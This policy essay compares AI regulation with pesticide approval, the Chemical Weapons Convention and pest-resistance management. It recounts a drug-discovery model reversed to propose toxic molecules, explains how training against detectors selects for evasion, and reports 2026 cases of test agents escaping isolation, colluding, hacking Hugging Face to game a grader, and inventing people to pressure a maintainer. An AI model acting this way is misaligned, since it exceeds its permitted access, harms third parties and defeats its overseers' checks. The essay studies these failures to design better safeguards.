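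In December 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader was looking for an insecticide cheaper than nicotine when he made what is now called tabun. According to Cotton's *Nerve gas*, it killed every louse in his tests, and a tiny spill affected his sight so badly that he and his assistant stopped work for three weeks. Tabun was far too toxic to sell, but the German armed forces began building a factory for it in 1939. By then Schrader had discovered sarin, which is even more toxic.

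Much the same happened in Britain after the war, when chemists at a subsidiary of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) developed a pesticide called amiton. It was so poisonous that the company withdrew it from sale. The research passed to Porton Down, the government's chemical weapons centre, and led to the V-series of nerve agents. Cotton credits Porton Down with VX, the best known of them, while Scientific American reports that an ICI laboratory made it first, in 1952.

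Both compounds failed as products because they were not selective enough, which is also why armies were interested in them. A law requiring approval before sale could have kept amiton off farms, but it could not have stopped governments from making VX as a weapon, because they did not need to sell it.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons without banning the chemicals that industry needs. Chloropicrin shows why this is difficult. It was among the 20 most-used farm pesticides in the United States in 2016, according to data in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, also lists it as a choking agent in its guide *What is a Chemical Weapon?*

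The negotiators' solution was the general purpose criterion, which treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose, so inspectors don't have to rely only on the owner's word. A waterworks may keep chlorine, but if it had a hundred times as much as it could use, its managers would have to explain why.

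The criterion also covers chemicals that did not exist when governments signed the treaty, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Member states did not agree to add Novichoks to the treaty's lists until the following year, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

The lists determine how closely governments and inspectors watch a chemical. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty, says chemicals are placed on the three lists according to their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness. Amiton is on the second list. States declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. States also declare plants that make large quantities of many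 unlisted organic chemicals. According to the American rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, this requirement is meant to identify plants capable of producing weapons, so the treaty directs its inspectors partly by capability even though its ban is based on purpose.

By July 2023 member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The treaty has been less effective against members that cheat. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined in 2013. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that inspectors on routine visits cooperate with the plant rather than investigate it. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at very short notice, and the other member cannot refuse, but no member demanded one in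 the treaty's first 25 years. A ban based on purpose is hard to evade by inventing something new, but it depends on a member being willing to accuse another.

### Approval before sale

American pesticide law was weak at first. The 1947 act required manufacturers to register their products, but Fisher and colleagues note that officials had no power to reject an application. A manufacturer whose product broke the rules could still insist on a "registration under protest". Congress let officials refuse products in 1964. In 1972 it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) not to register pesticides that did unreasonable harm to the environment, and gave the agency four years to re-examine every older product. The EPA had made so little progress by 1988 that Congress set a new nine-year timetable.

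The applicant must now show that the product will not generally cause unreasonable harm in normal use. According to EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*, officials examine factors including the ingredients, the crop, and the amount and timing of each use. They also approve all the wording on the label, and anyone who uses the product in a way the label doesn't allow breaks federal law. A company must apply again to add a new use. Only people with special certification may use the more dangerous products. The agency reviews every registration at least once every 15 years.

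The company supplies the tests and pays for them, so it has an interest in the results. To guard against bias, EPA publishes standard test methods, audits laboratories and collects the raw data so that its own scientists can check the conclusions. Regulators learned the need for such checks in the 1970s, when federal investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the largest American testing firms, had faked results for pesticides and drugs. A jury convicted three of its former managers in 1983.

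The consultancy AgbioInvestor estimated in 2024, for the industry body CropLife International, that bringing a new pesticide from discovery to sale costs about $300 million and takes 12 years. Most of that time is spent on research and testing rather than waiting for officials, but the process takes far longer than the few months between successive leading AI models.

### From a rat to a legal limit

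EPA's *Assessing Human Health Risk from Pesticides* defines risk as toxicity × exposure. To set a limit on exposure, toxicologists feed groups of animals different doses and find the highest one that causes no observable harm, say 5 mg a day per kilogram of a rat's body weight. They then divide that dose by safety factors.

| Step | Daily limit per kg of body weight |
|---|---|
| No harm observed in rats | 5 mg |
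| Divide by 10, because people may be more sensitive than rats | 0.5 mg |
| Divide by 10, because some people are more sensitive than others | 0.05 mg |
| Divide by 10, to protect infants and children | 0.005 mg |

A 15 kg child could then take in 0.075 mg a day. If apples carry 0.2 mg of the pesticide per kilogram, the child reaches the limit at 375 g, or about two large apples. Without the last factor, the limit would be about 20 apples.

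A dose can be harmful even if a study observes no harm. If a dose injures 5% of animals and toxicologists test 20, there is about a 36% chance that they see no injury (0.95^20). The safety factors partly make up for this, although their size is a convention. Naidenko traces the hundredfold margin for differences between species and between individuals to 1954, and notes later research suggesting that people can differ in sensitivity by more than ten times. EPA can also add factors for gaps in the data, for example when even the lowest dose tested did some harm.

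The children's factor dates from a 1996 law, which makes it the default unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. Naidenko, of the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter limits, reviewed assessments from 2011 to 2019. For pesticides other than organophosphates, malathion's chemical family, the agency had added a children's factor for long-term exposure through food in only five of 41 cases. This doesn't prove that the other 36 limits were unsafe, since the agency may have had good data. The case of the fungicide tebuconazole is more troubling. The agency's scientists recommended a tenfold factor in 1998, but in 2008 the agency cut it to three, citing an unpublished analysis.

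In 2015 the agency proposed the full tenfold factor for organophosphates. EPA's *OP risk assessment approach* (2015) cites uncertainty about how much exposure affects a child's developing brain. The studies of people had measured breakdown products in urine that many of these pesticides share, so it was hard to attribute effects to any particular one. Two years later the agency reversed the decision for chlorpyrifos, then the most heavily used organophosphate.

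### DDT and two ways of deciding

American pesticide regulation is largely risk-based. Officials generally weigh the harm a pesticide will do in use against its benefits, though for residues in food they ignore the benefits and require "reasonable certainty of no harm". The European Union's 2009 regulation adds hazard-based exclusions, which depend on the harm a substance can do rather than on how much of it people are likely to be exposed to. Officials must normally refuse, for example, substances in the most clearly established classes of carcinogens and substances that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things. The regulation allows a few narrow exceptions, including some for negligible exposure.

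The same products often raise concern under both approaches. Naidenko found three pesticides to which American officials applied the full tenfold children's factor for long-term exposure in food. None had EU approval in January 2020. The Americans set a lower limit and kept the products on sale. But EU approvals can lapse for other reasons, so the exclusions may not explain why these three lacked approval.

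DDT is the best argument for excluding some hazards outright. The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that it killed insects, and during the Second World War the Allies dusted more than a million people in Naples with it to stop typhus. It seemed remarkably safe, and American shops began selling it in 1945, before the government had any system for registering pesticides.

The short-term poisoning tests of the time could not have revealed the main problem with DDT. It lasts for years, collects in fat and becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain. Birds of prey took in enough to thin their eggshells, which then broke in the nest. The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggs in old collections with newer ones and reported in 1967 that the shells had become thinner about 20 years earlier. By 1963 only about 400 pairs of bald eagles were nesting in the United States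 outside Alaska. The EPA banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

Chemists could measure how long DDT lasted and whether it built up in fat. A regulator with the EU's exclusions could have refused it for those properties alone, without foreseeing that it would lead to broken birds' eggs. But without an exception for emergencies, that regulator would also have refused DDT when it was saving people from typhus and malaria. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricts DDT but still allows its use against disease-carrying mosquitoes.

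### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how people might misuse AI that designs drugs. The company used an AI model to propose new medicines and reject any that looked toxic. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues changed the model to favour toxicity instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that in less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules, including VX and other known chemical weapons. The model predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

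The team published its results in 2022. It did not make or test any of the molecules, so the experiment showed only what the model predicted, and Urbina told Chemistry World that some predictions were bound to be false positives. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who hopes to build safety into a product, because the company's model had to learn to recognise poisons to become good at avoiding them. Schrader faced a similar problem, since the knowledge needed to improve an insecticide could also be used to make a more dangerous one.

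Critics replied that designing a weapon is the easy part. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice, and that regulation could be premature. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac doubted that more toxic compounds would make much difference, since existing weapons are toxic enough. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that anyone in the field could have done the same, but concluded that new rules would hinder research without stopping a determined state.

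These were good answers in 2022 to a model that only proposed molecules. They are less reassuring about general AI models, because the critics relied on the practical difficulty of making a weapon, and general models can answer follow-up questions and help plan and troubleshoot a project. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it concerns capable groups more than beginners. The critics may still be right that making a weapon is the hardest step, but regulators can no longer assume that AI is useless for it.

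Urbina's team suggested screening users before giving them access and keeping models on the owner's servers, where the owner could limit what each user generates. Pesticide law offers a precedent for both measures by allowing only certified people to apply restricted products.

### What AI laws require at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act uses both kinds of rule. It bans some uses by purpose, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December.

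For "high-risk" uses, such as choosing between job applicants, the Act requires an assessment before sale. In most of these cases the supplier assesses its own system, without an official or outside examiner. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the July amendments also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028.

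The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models depend on capability, with training compute as a rough proxy. A developer of one of the most capable models that has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model. This report is the closest existing equivalent to a pesticide company's application, except that the developer doesn't have to wait for approval. The Commission can demand changes or have a model withdrawn, but only after release.

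California and New York require less. California's law makes large developers have a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. WXXI News reported in October that New York's RAISE Act would require developers to register from November. Neither state can block a model's release. In that respect both laws resemble American pesticide law in 1947, when the government could collect information about a product but not keep it off the market. Registration gave Congress a system to strengthen later, but doing so took 17 years.

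Rules that rely on companies to arrange their own checks can also produce very little evidence. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Employers decide whether the law covers their tool, so nobody can tell how many of the other 373 broke it. Pesticide law avoids this problem because a company must submit data to get permission to sell its product.

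### A fixed product, a measurable dose and a known use

Pesticide approval works because the product stays the same after officials examine it. Every can has the approved ingredients, and a company that changes them has to tell the agency. AI developers update their models every few months, and their customers connect them to new tools. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can run programs on a company's network. Regulators could deal with part of this by approving a particular version with particular tools and requiring a new application when either changes substantially, as pesticide companies must apply again for a new use. This would not work for published weights, because anyone can retrain them.

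The lack of a measurable dose is harder to fix. Halving the pesticide residue on apples halves the exposure of everyone who eats them. Suppose 100 million people use an AI model and ten of them want help with a chemical weapon. The average user's exposure to dangerous advice is close to zero, and halving everyone's use of the model would still leave all ten with access. A dose is more meaningful for harms that build up, such as dependence on an AI companion, because researchers can compare hours of use with effects.

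AI developers have still tried to use safety factors. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, aimed to detect that a model was approaching dangerous abilities while it had about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach them. This factor of six, like the toxicologists' factor of ten, was largely a matter of judgement. But toxicologists knew that a smaller dose of the same substance would do less harm, whereas a small improvement in training can produce an ability that earlier tests showed no sign of. Such a margin is worth having, but it can't support a claim that a model is "a hundred times safer than necessary".

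A pesticide's label names the crops it will be used on, but nothing comparable exists for a model that people use for homework, medical questions and programming. Many AI products do have a known use, however, and a hiring tool could go through a process very similar to pesticide approval. Suppliers might try to avoid this by calling their product general-purpose. American law defines a pesticide by intent, but judges that intent partly by evidence other than the company's own claims. Fisher and colleagues report that one court asked whether the company could expect a reasonable consumer to use its product against pests. A regulator could similarly ask whether an AI company could expect employers to use its product to reject applicants.

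For general-purpose models, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide than the pesticide label. A ban on using AI to develop chemical weapons should cover every model, including future ones. Capability rules would then determine which models should be inspected more closely. These rules should be strictest for abilities with few legitimate users, just as the treaty's lists are based partly on commercial usefulness. Very few people need help with nerve agents, so refusing it does little harm, but a rule against helping with chemistry in general would block many legitimate uses, as a ban on chlorine would.

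The choice between risk and hazard should depend on whether the developer can still control the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict users and correct mistakes, so a regulator can reasonably weigh risks against benefits. Published weights are more like DDT, because they persist and nobody can recall them. If a model could give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon once its safeguards were removed, a regulator should refuse to allow the weights to be published, without trying to estimate how many people would misuse them. This would deprive researchers and small companies of some useful models, which is a reason to keep the list of excluded abilities short.

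The rule of approval before sale suits AI products with a specific use almost as it stands, but it needs to change for the most capable general-purpose models. Officials should approve each version of these models together with its tools and conditions of access, and review it within months instead of 15 years. Developers can supply the evidence, provided that officials set the test methods, see the raw results and can repeat the tests. If approved models regularly caused serious harm that the tests had missed, regulators would need to rely less on testing and more on restricting access. If people could download equally capable models from countries without such a rule before officials reached a decision, requiring approval would delay careful companies while protecting very few people.

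## Pest resistance, released organisms and controls that must face adaptation

Insects can evolve resistance to an approved pesticide, so it may stop working after enough seasons even though nobody has changed the product or broken a rule. AI safeguards could fail in a similar way, because both AI models and the people who misuse them can change in response.

### How resistance spreads

A treatment selects for resistance that already exists in the pest population. A few insects carry a protective gene before the farmer first applies the treatment. Because it kills most of the others, these insects produce much of the next generation. Each further treatment again favors any trait that helps insects survive it.

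Scientists have followed this process closely in Bt crops, which farmers have grown since 1996. These are varieties of maize, cotton and other crops with a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene lets the plants make a protein that kills certain insects that eat them but harms few other species.

Every insect inherits one copy of each gene from each parent. Suppose one copy in 1,000 gives resistance to the Bt protein, and the resistance is recessive, meaning it protects only insects with two such copies. One insect in a million has two (0.001 × 0.001). About one in 500 has a single copy and dies on the crop, as do insects with none.

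If 10 million insects all feed on Bt plants, about ten survive, and all their offspring are resistant. To prevent this, farmers can plant part of their land with an ordinary crop, called a refuge, where insects without the resistance gene can live. If a tenth of the insects feed in the refuge, about nine resistant insects survive on the Bt plants while a million insects grow up in the refuge, so the resistant ones nearly always mate with insects from the refuge. Almost all of their offspring inherit only one copy of the gene and die if they feed on Bt plants. After one generation, the gene's frequency rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.009 in 1,000.

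The gene spreads faster as insects with two copies become more common. By the same arithmetic, its frequency takes about 100 generations to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but only about 15 more to pass 1 in 2. Farmers would notice almost nothing until the last few generations.

In *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, Carrière and Tabashnik (2023) ran a computer model from the same starting frequency. The table shows how many generations passed before the gene's frequency exceeded one half.

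| Refuge's share of the crop | Gene protects only insects with two copies | Gene also partly protects carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 5 |
| 10% | 129 | 7 |
| 20% | 270 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, carriers get about a quarter of the protection that two copies give. Even a refuge covering half the crop would then delay resistance by only 29 generations. The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds on cotton, has five generations a year in Arizona, so 129 generations would take about 26 years and seven less than a year and a half.

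Refuges therefore work best when the plants make enough protein to kill carriers. The EPA considers the dose high enough if the plants kill at least 99.99% of ordinary insects. A weaker dose might still save this year's harvest, but it lets carriers breed.

### Thirty years of Bt crops

*Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) examined field evidence from 73 cases, each covering one pest species' response to one Bt protein in one country. In 26 cases, some populations had evolved "practical resistance", meaning that more than half the insects were resistant and the crop had become less effective. Another 17 showed early warning signs of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. By April 2026, there were at least 35 cases of practical resistance, according to Wang, Kerns and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating cross-resistance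 and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt*.

When resistance appeared, it usually appeared quickly. In the 16 cases of resistance that Tabashnik and Carrière (2017) reviewed, scientists collected the first resistant insects an average of 5.2 years after farmers began planting the crop. This average understates the expected lifetime of a Bt crop because it leaves out crops that were still working. In 17 other cases, insects had shown no loss of susceptibility after an average of 10.6 years.

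Pests took between zero and ten years to become resistant in the 16 cases. Western corn rootworms were resistant to one Bt protein before farmers could buy the maize that produced it, because they had already adapted to a related protein. Evidence of resistance took an average of 3.4 years to be published after the resistant insects were collected.

A high dose clearly helped keep insects susceptible. Among the cases with suitable data, the crop met the high-dose standard in nine of the 13 where insects remained susceptible and in none of the 17 where they had begun to resist.

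Large refuges could partly make up for a dose that was too low. Australian officials knew that their first Bt cotton did not fully meet the standard, so from 1996 they required refuges of at least 70%. In 2004 growers switched within a year to cotton that made two Bt proteins. The United States required refuges as small as 4%, and American farmers grew one-protein and two-protein cotton side by side for eight years, which let insects adapt to one protein at a time. The main Australian pest remained susceptible to both proteins, while its American relative became resistant to both. However, the two pests are different species. A 70% refuge also means giving up the new crop on most of the land.

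The pink bollworm is a better comparison because the same species attacks cotton in several countries. Tabashnik (2025), in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*, reports that American farmers planted refuges for the first ten years and saw no resistance. In India, where refuges were scarce, the insect evolved resistance to two Bt proteins in under ten years. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce, then fell after farmers switched to cheaper second-generation seed. A quarter of that seed grew into plants without the Bt protein, which accidentally created refuges. This reversal is probably the best field evidence that refuges work, because it happened in the same places with the same pest.

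Refuges can't help much if resistance is already common. According to *Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance*, a realistic starting frequency for one resistance gene in western corn rootworm is one in five, 200 times the figure in the example above. Maize containing the protein this gene protects against failed after six years. The European corn borer, in which resistance genes were rare and recessive, has remained under control in the United States for decades.

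Farmers also have reasons to skimp on refuges. Carrière, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Governing evolution*, describe a pest's susceptibility as a shared resource that each grower can use up. A farmer who skips the refuge gets more protection now, but the neighbours share the resistance that develops later. In India, traders sold unapproved Bt cotton seed without any refuge seed. American rules require a company to stop selling the affected Bt seed to a grower it catches breaking refuge rules twice in five years, but the grower can buy from a competitor. If an AI developer bans a customer for misuse, the customer can similarly go to another developer.

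### Controls that breed

Biological control uses one living thing against another, usually an imported insect that attacks the pest in the pest's native region. If the insect establishes itself, it spreads unaided and keeps working at little further cost. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* puts the benefits of the main American programmes against weeds in the twentieth century at more than $180 million a year, after research costs.

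Before a release, scientists test the insect's host range, the set of species it can live on. They keep it in quarantine and offer it the target weed's closest relatives first, because an insect that eats one plant is most likely to eat similar ones. They then try more distant relatives, along with valuable crops and rare native plants. In a "no-choice" test, the insect has to eat the plant in its cage or starve. If it starves, it is very unlikely to harm that plant outdoors. An insect that eats the plant may still ignore it when the weed is within reach, so scientists then run tests with both present. Officials then decide whether to allow the release.

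Australia had the best-known success. By the 1920s prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, had spread across about 24 million hectares. Scientists released an Argentine moth called *Cactoblastis* in 1926, and within about seven years its caterpillars had destroyed most of the cactus. The moth eats little except cacti, and Australia has no native cacti.

North America has many native prickly pears. In 1957 officials released the same moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it now attacks native species. Its diet had not changed, but it had spread to countries that had never agreed to the release.

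The cane toad is the best-known failure. In 1935 Australian scientists brought toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. They had not properly tested what else the toads would eat, or whether the toads would poison their predators. The toads had little effect on the beetles, whose adults feed high on the cane and whose grubs live underground. But the toads ate many other small animals, and their poison killed native predators, including large lizards and quolls, which are cat-sized marsupials. The toads have since spread across northern Australia.

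The toads also adapted after 1935, so even a careful test that year could not have measured the traits they later evolved. In 2006 the biologist Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that toads at the edge of the invasion had longer legs than those in areas the toads had long occupied, and that the edge was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first.

Released organisms replace their own losses, which makes a release cheap but also usually irreversible. Removing most of them achieves little unless someone also finds the rest.

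Disasters on this scale have been rare. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99% of the 512 agents that people had released against weeds. Some harm may have gone unnoticed, since ecologists don't monitor every plant that an insect might reach. The figure also leaves out animals released against insects, such as the toad. Still, it suggests that choosing specialised insects and testing them works well.

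Some living controls die out on their own because they cannot reproduce. Workers can rear pink bollworms in a factory, sterilise the moths with radiation and release them to mate with wild ones, which then produce no offspring. Between 2006 and 2014 they released 11.4 billion in Arizona. Together with Bt cotton, the sterile moths helped to eradicate the pest, which the American government declared eradicated in 2018. The drawback is that releases can take continuing effort. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* describes an earlier programme in California that released moths every season for more than 20 years just to keep the pest out.

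### Selection during AI training

Training a model against a detector of misbehaviour can select for misbehaviour that the detector misses. Reinforcement learning resembles pesticide use fairly closely here, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An evasive behaviour must appear at least occasionally before training can strengthen it, much as a resistance gene must already exist for spraying to spread it. A behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts would appear about ten times in a run of 10 million. The rootworm case therefore suggests that developers should measure how common such behaviour is before this training starts.

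Refuges have no good equivalent in training, because they rely on insects from the refuge mating with resistant ones, which dilutes the resistance gene in the next generation. If a developer left a tenth of a model's attempts unchecked by the detector, the pressure to evade it would weaken slightly, but those attempts would not remove any evasion the model had learned.

A more serious difference is that resistance in insects is visible, because caterpillars survive and eat the crop when a Bt protein stops working. A detector that stops working raises fewer alarms, but so does a working detector when the model has improved. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs at least one other detector that it never uses in training.

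That reserve becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it directly. Suppose a training method always produces a model with the same hidden fault, and the reserve detector finds the fault 90% of the time. If the developer abandons the method after one failure, a faulty model gets through 10% of the time. If the developer tests up to ten slightly different versions, the chance that one passes is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), assuming that each change affects only whether the detector finds the fault. Developers should record every attempt and treat a pass on the tenth as much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

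Tabashnik and Carrière found that combining proteins in one Bt plant works better than alternating them, although pest managers often recommend rotating treatments. If resistance to each of two proteins is recessive, with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the genes are independent, only one insect in a trillion can survive both. This advantage largely disappears if insects already resist one of the proteins. American farmers now depend on a single Bt protein, Vip3Aa, against the corn earworm, according to *Fitness costs associated with Vip3Aa resistance on various hosts in Helicoverpa zea*. Australian farmers added Vip3Aa to their cotton while the two older proteins still worked, so they kept the protection of all three.

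AI developers should likewise combine different detectors from the start instead of adding a new one after the old one fails. They also need to test whether a model that evades one detector tends to evade the others. Even in insects, biologists can't reliably predict whether resistance to one toxin will carry over to another. Wang and colleagues bred five strains of corn earworm that resisted the Bt protein Vip3Aa and tested them against older Bt proteins. One strain was 65 times harder to kill with one of the older proteins, and another was 17 times easier to kill with a different one.

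A control held in reserve may also be weaker than it looks. *Resistance to Vip3Aa* reports that, even before farmers began using that protein, genes for resisting it were more common in two Australian pests than the refuge strategy assumes. Similarly, an unused detector of AI misbehaviour needs testing with planted examples before anyone relies on it.

### Publishing a model as a release

Nobody can recall published model weights. They do not breed as released organisms do, but people copy them and retrain them for new purposes, so the model that eventually causes harm may differ from the one the developer tested. As with the moth on Nevis, releasing them in one country in effect releases them everywhere.

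Host-range testing suggests that developers should test a model for effects outside its intended task before publishing it, beginning with the most closely related tasks. For a programming model, these would include breaking into computers, and for a model that designs medicines, designing poisons. Testers could then move on to less related tasks, always including the few that could cause a catastrophe.

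The no-choice test also has a useful equivalent for AI. In a secure laboratory, testers could retrain the model to do a dangerous task, spending more than a likely attacker could afford. If the model still did the task badly, that would be much better evidence of safety than a refusal from the original model, since people have removed such refusals for a few hundred dollars.

Passing these tests would mean less for a general-purpose model than for an insect. Botanists can use the family tree of plants to choose which species to test next, but nobody has a comparable map of tasks. The insects that pass are also specialists, while a general-purpose model is more like the toad, which eats almost anything it can swallow. Biologists today would probably reject a toad with little testing because it is a generalist. Rejecting all general-purpose models for that reason would be too strict, because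 their wide range of uses is also their main benefit.

The 99% record does not carry over to AI either, because it comes from organisms whose worst known effect was serious damage to native plants. Even if published models did as well, one serious failure in several hundred would be unacceptable if it could cause a pandemic.

Keeping a model on the developer's own servers is more like releasing sterile moths. The developer has to keep paying to run it, but can stop the release by switching it off. This is a good reason to offer a new model only through those servers first and publish the weights later, once people have used it widely enough to reveal effects that the tests missed.

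### Adaptation with and without foresight

Insect populations adapt to Bt proteins only as resistant insects outbreed the others, which involves no planning. An AI agent, however, may recognise an obstacle and plan a way round it within a single task, with no change to its weights. People who attack AI systems can do this too, and they can share a successful method with thousands of others the same day.

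The speed of adaptation determines what monitoring can achieve. In the United States and Canada, companies that developed Bt maize must test insects for resistance every year, as *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology* explains. Annual testing is frequent enough when resistance takes years to spread. Checking a model after each stage of training could similarly reveal selection during training, but it could miss a plan that an agent forms and carries out in an hour.

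Monitoring is also of little use unless someone has decided what to do about the results. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* (Yan, Jing and Wang, 2026) proposes a planned response to each level of evidence. An early warning leads to more sampling and a search for other explanations, such as mislabelled seed. Confirmed resistance leads to changes in how farmers use the crop, and if the crop is failing in the field, the company phases out or replaces the Bt protein. One author works for Syngenta, which sells Bt seed, so a regulator might want earlier action than the paper suggests.

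An early warning for an AI detector might be a drop in the share of planted violations it catches, from 95% to 80% in a month. The developer would test more and check whether the planted examples had become harder. If the reserve detector then found misbehaviour that the training detector had missed, the developer would stop training against the training detector and return to an earlier version of the model. If the misbehaviour appeared in public use, the developer would withdraw the model or the ability concerned.

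Pest managers expect every control to fail and prepare for it. AI developers can follow the same rule, but they also need a check that they never train against, because training can appear to have succeeded when the model has only learned to defeat the detector. They should combine different safeguards while all of them still work, keep at least one detector in reserve, and decide in advance what they will do when a safeguard weakens. Host-range testing also transfers to published models if it includes deliberate retraining, but refuges do not transfer. If reserve detectors kept agreeing with training detectors over several generations of models, developers could train against detectors with more confidence. If models regularly defeated safeguards they had never encountered in training, managing selection would not be enough, and developers would need to rely much more on limiting what the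 models can reach.

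## What changes when the technology itself acts

Most of the borrowed rules were developed for technologies that cannot try to evade them. The rules share five assumptions, though each rule relies on some more than others.

| Assumption | Rules that rely on it most |
|---|---|
| The technology does nothing until someone uses it | Approval before sale, as for pesticides |
| A person chooses the harm | Bans based on purpose and checks on users, as for toxic chemicals |
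| The technology stays where its owner puts it | Counting and inspection, as for nuclear material |
| Barriers fail by chance | Estimates of accident risk, as for reactors |
| A test shows how the technology will behave in use | Safety cases and approval tests |

With insects, the last two assumptions become less reliable, but only over generations. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents had attacked real targets during tests, which casts doubt on all five assumptions.

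### Three reports from the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret answer. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents made contact on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

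The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Most already had the right answer, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automatic grader to check how they had found it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

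Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, including six in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. In four runs, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

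Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

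| Models and tests | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5, AISI challenge | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI challenge | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models, AISI challenge | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude models, Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

The testers had switched off filters that block hacking in the public versions, so these shares are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. AISI's rate is also not comparable with Anthropic's, because AISI counted any serious action outside the challenge, while Anthropic counted break-ins across a large and varied set of tests.

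### Use and intent

Pesticide law can concentrate on sales because a pesticide that nobody sells reaches very few people. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that began at sale would not have covered it. A better precedent from the same law is the permit that American manufacturers need before they test an unregistered pesticide. Regulators could require a similar permit before a company tests agents that can hack.

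One permit at the start of a test would not be enough. People started all these runs and chose the tasks, but some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to work for many days and strayed far from what anyone had asked for. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on a judgement it made when the test began. He thinks testers should reassess a long task each time the agent gains a new capability, and consider whether to let it continue.

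The assumption that a person chooses the harm fails more completely. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its owner's purpose. If an inspector had asked OpenAI its purpose, the company could have truthfully said that it was measuring a model's hacking ability in order to choose safeguards. Screening customers would not have helped either, because OpenAI itself was running the model.

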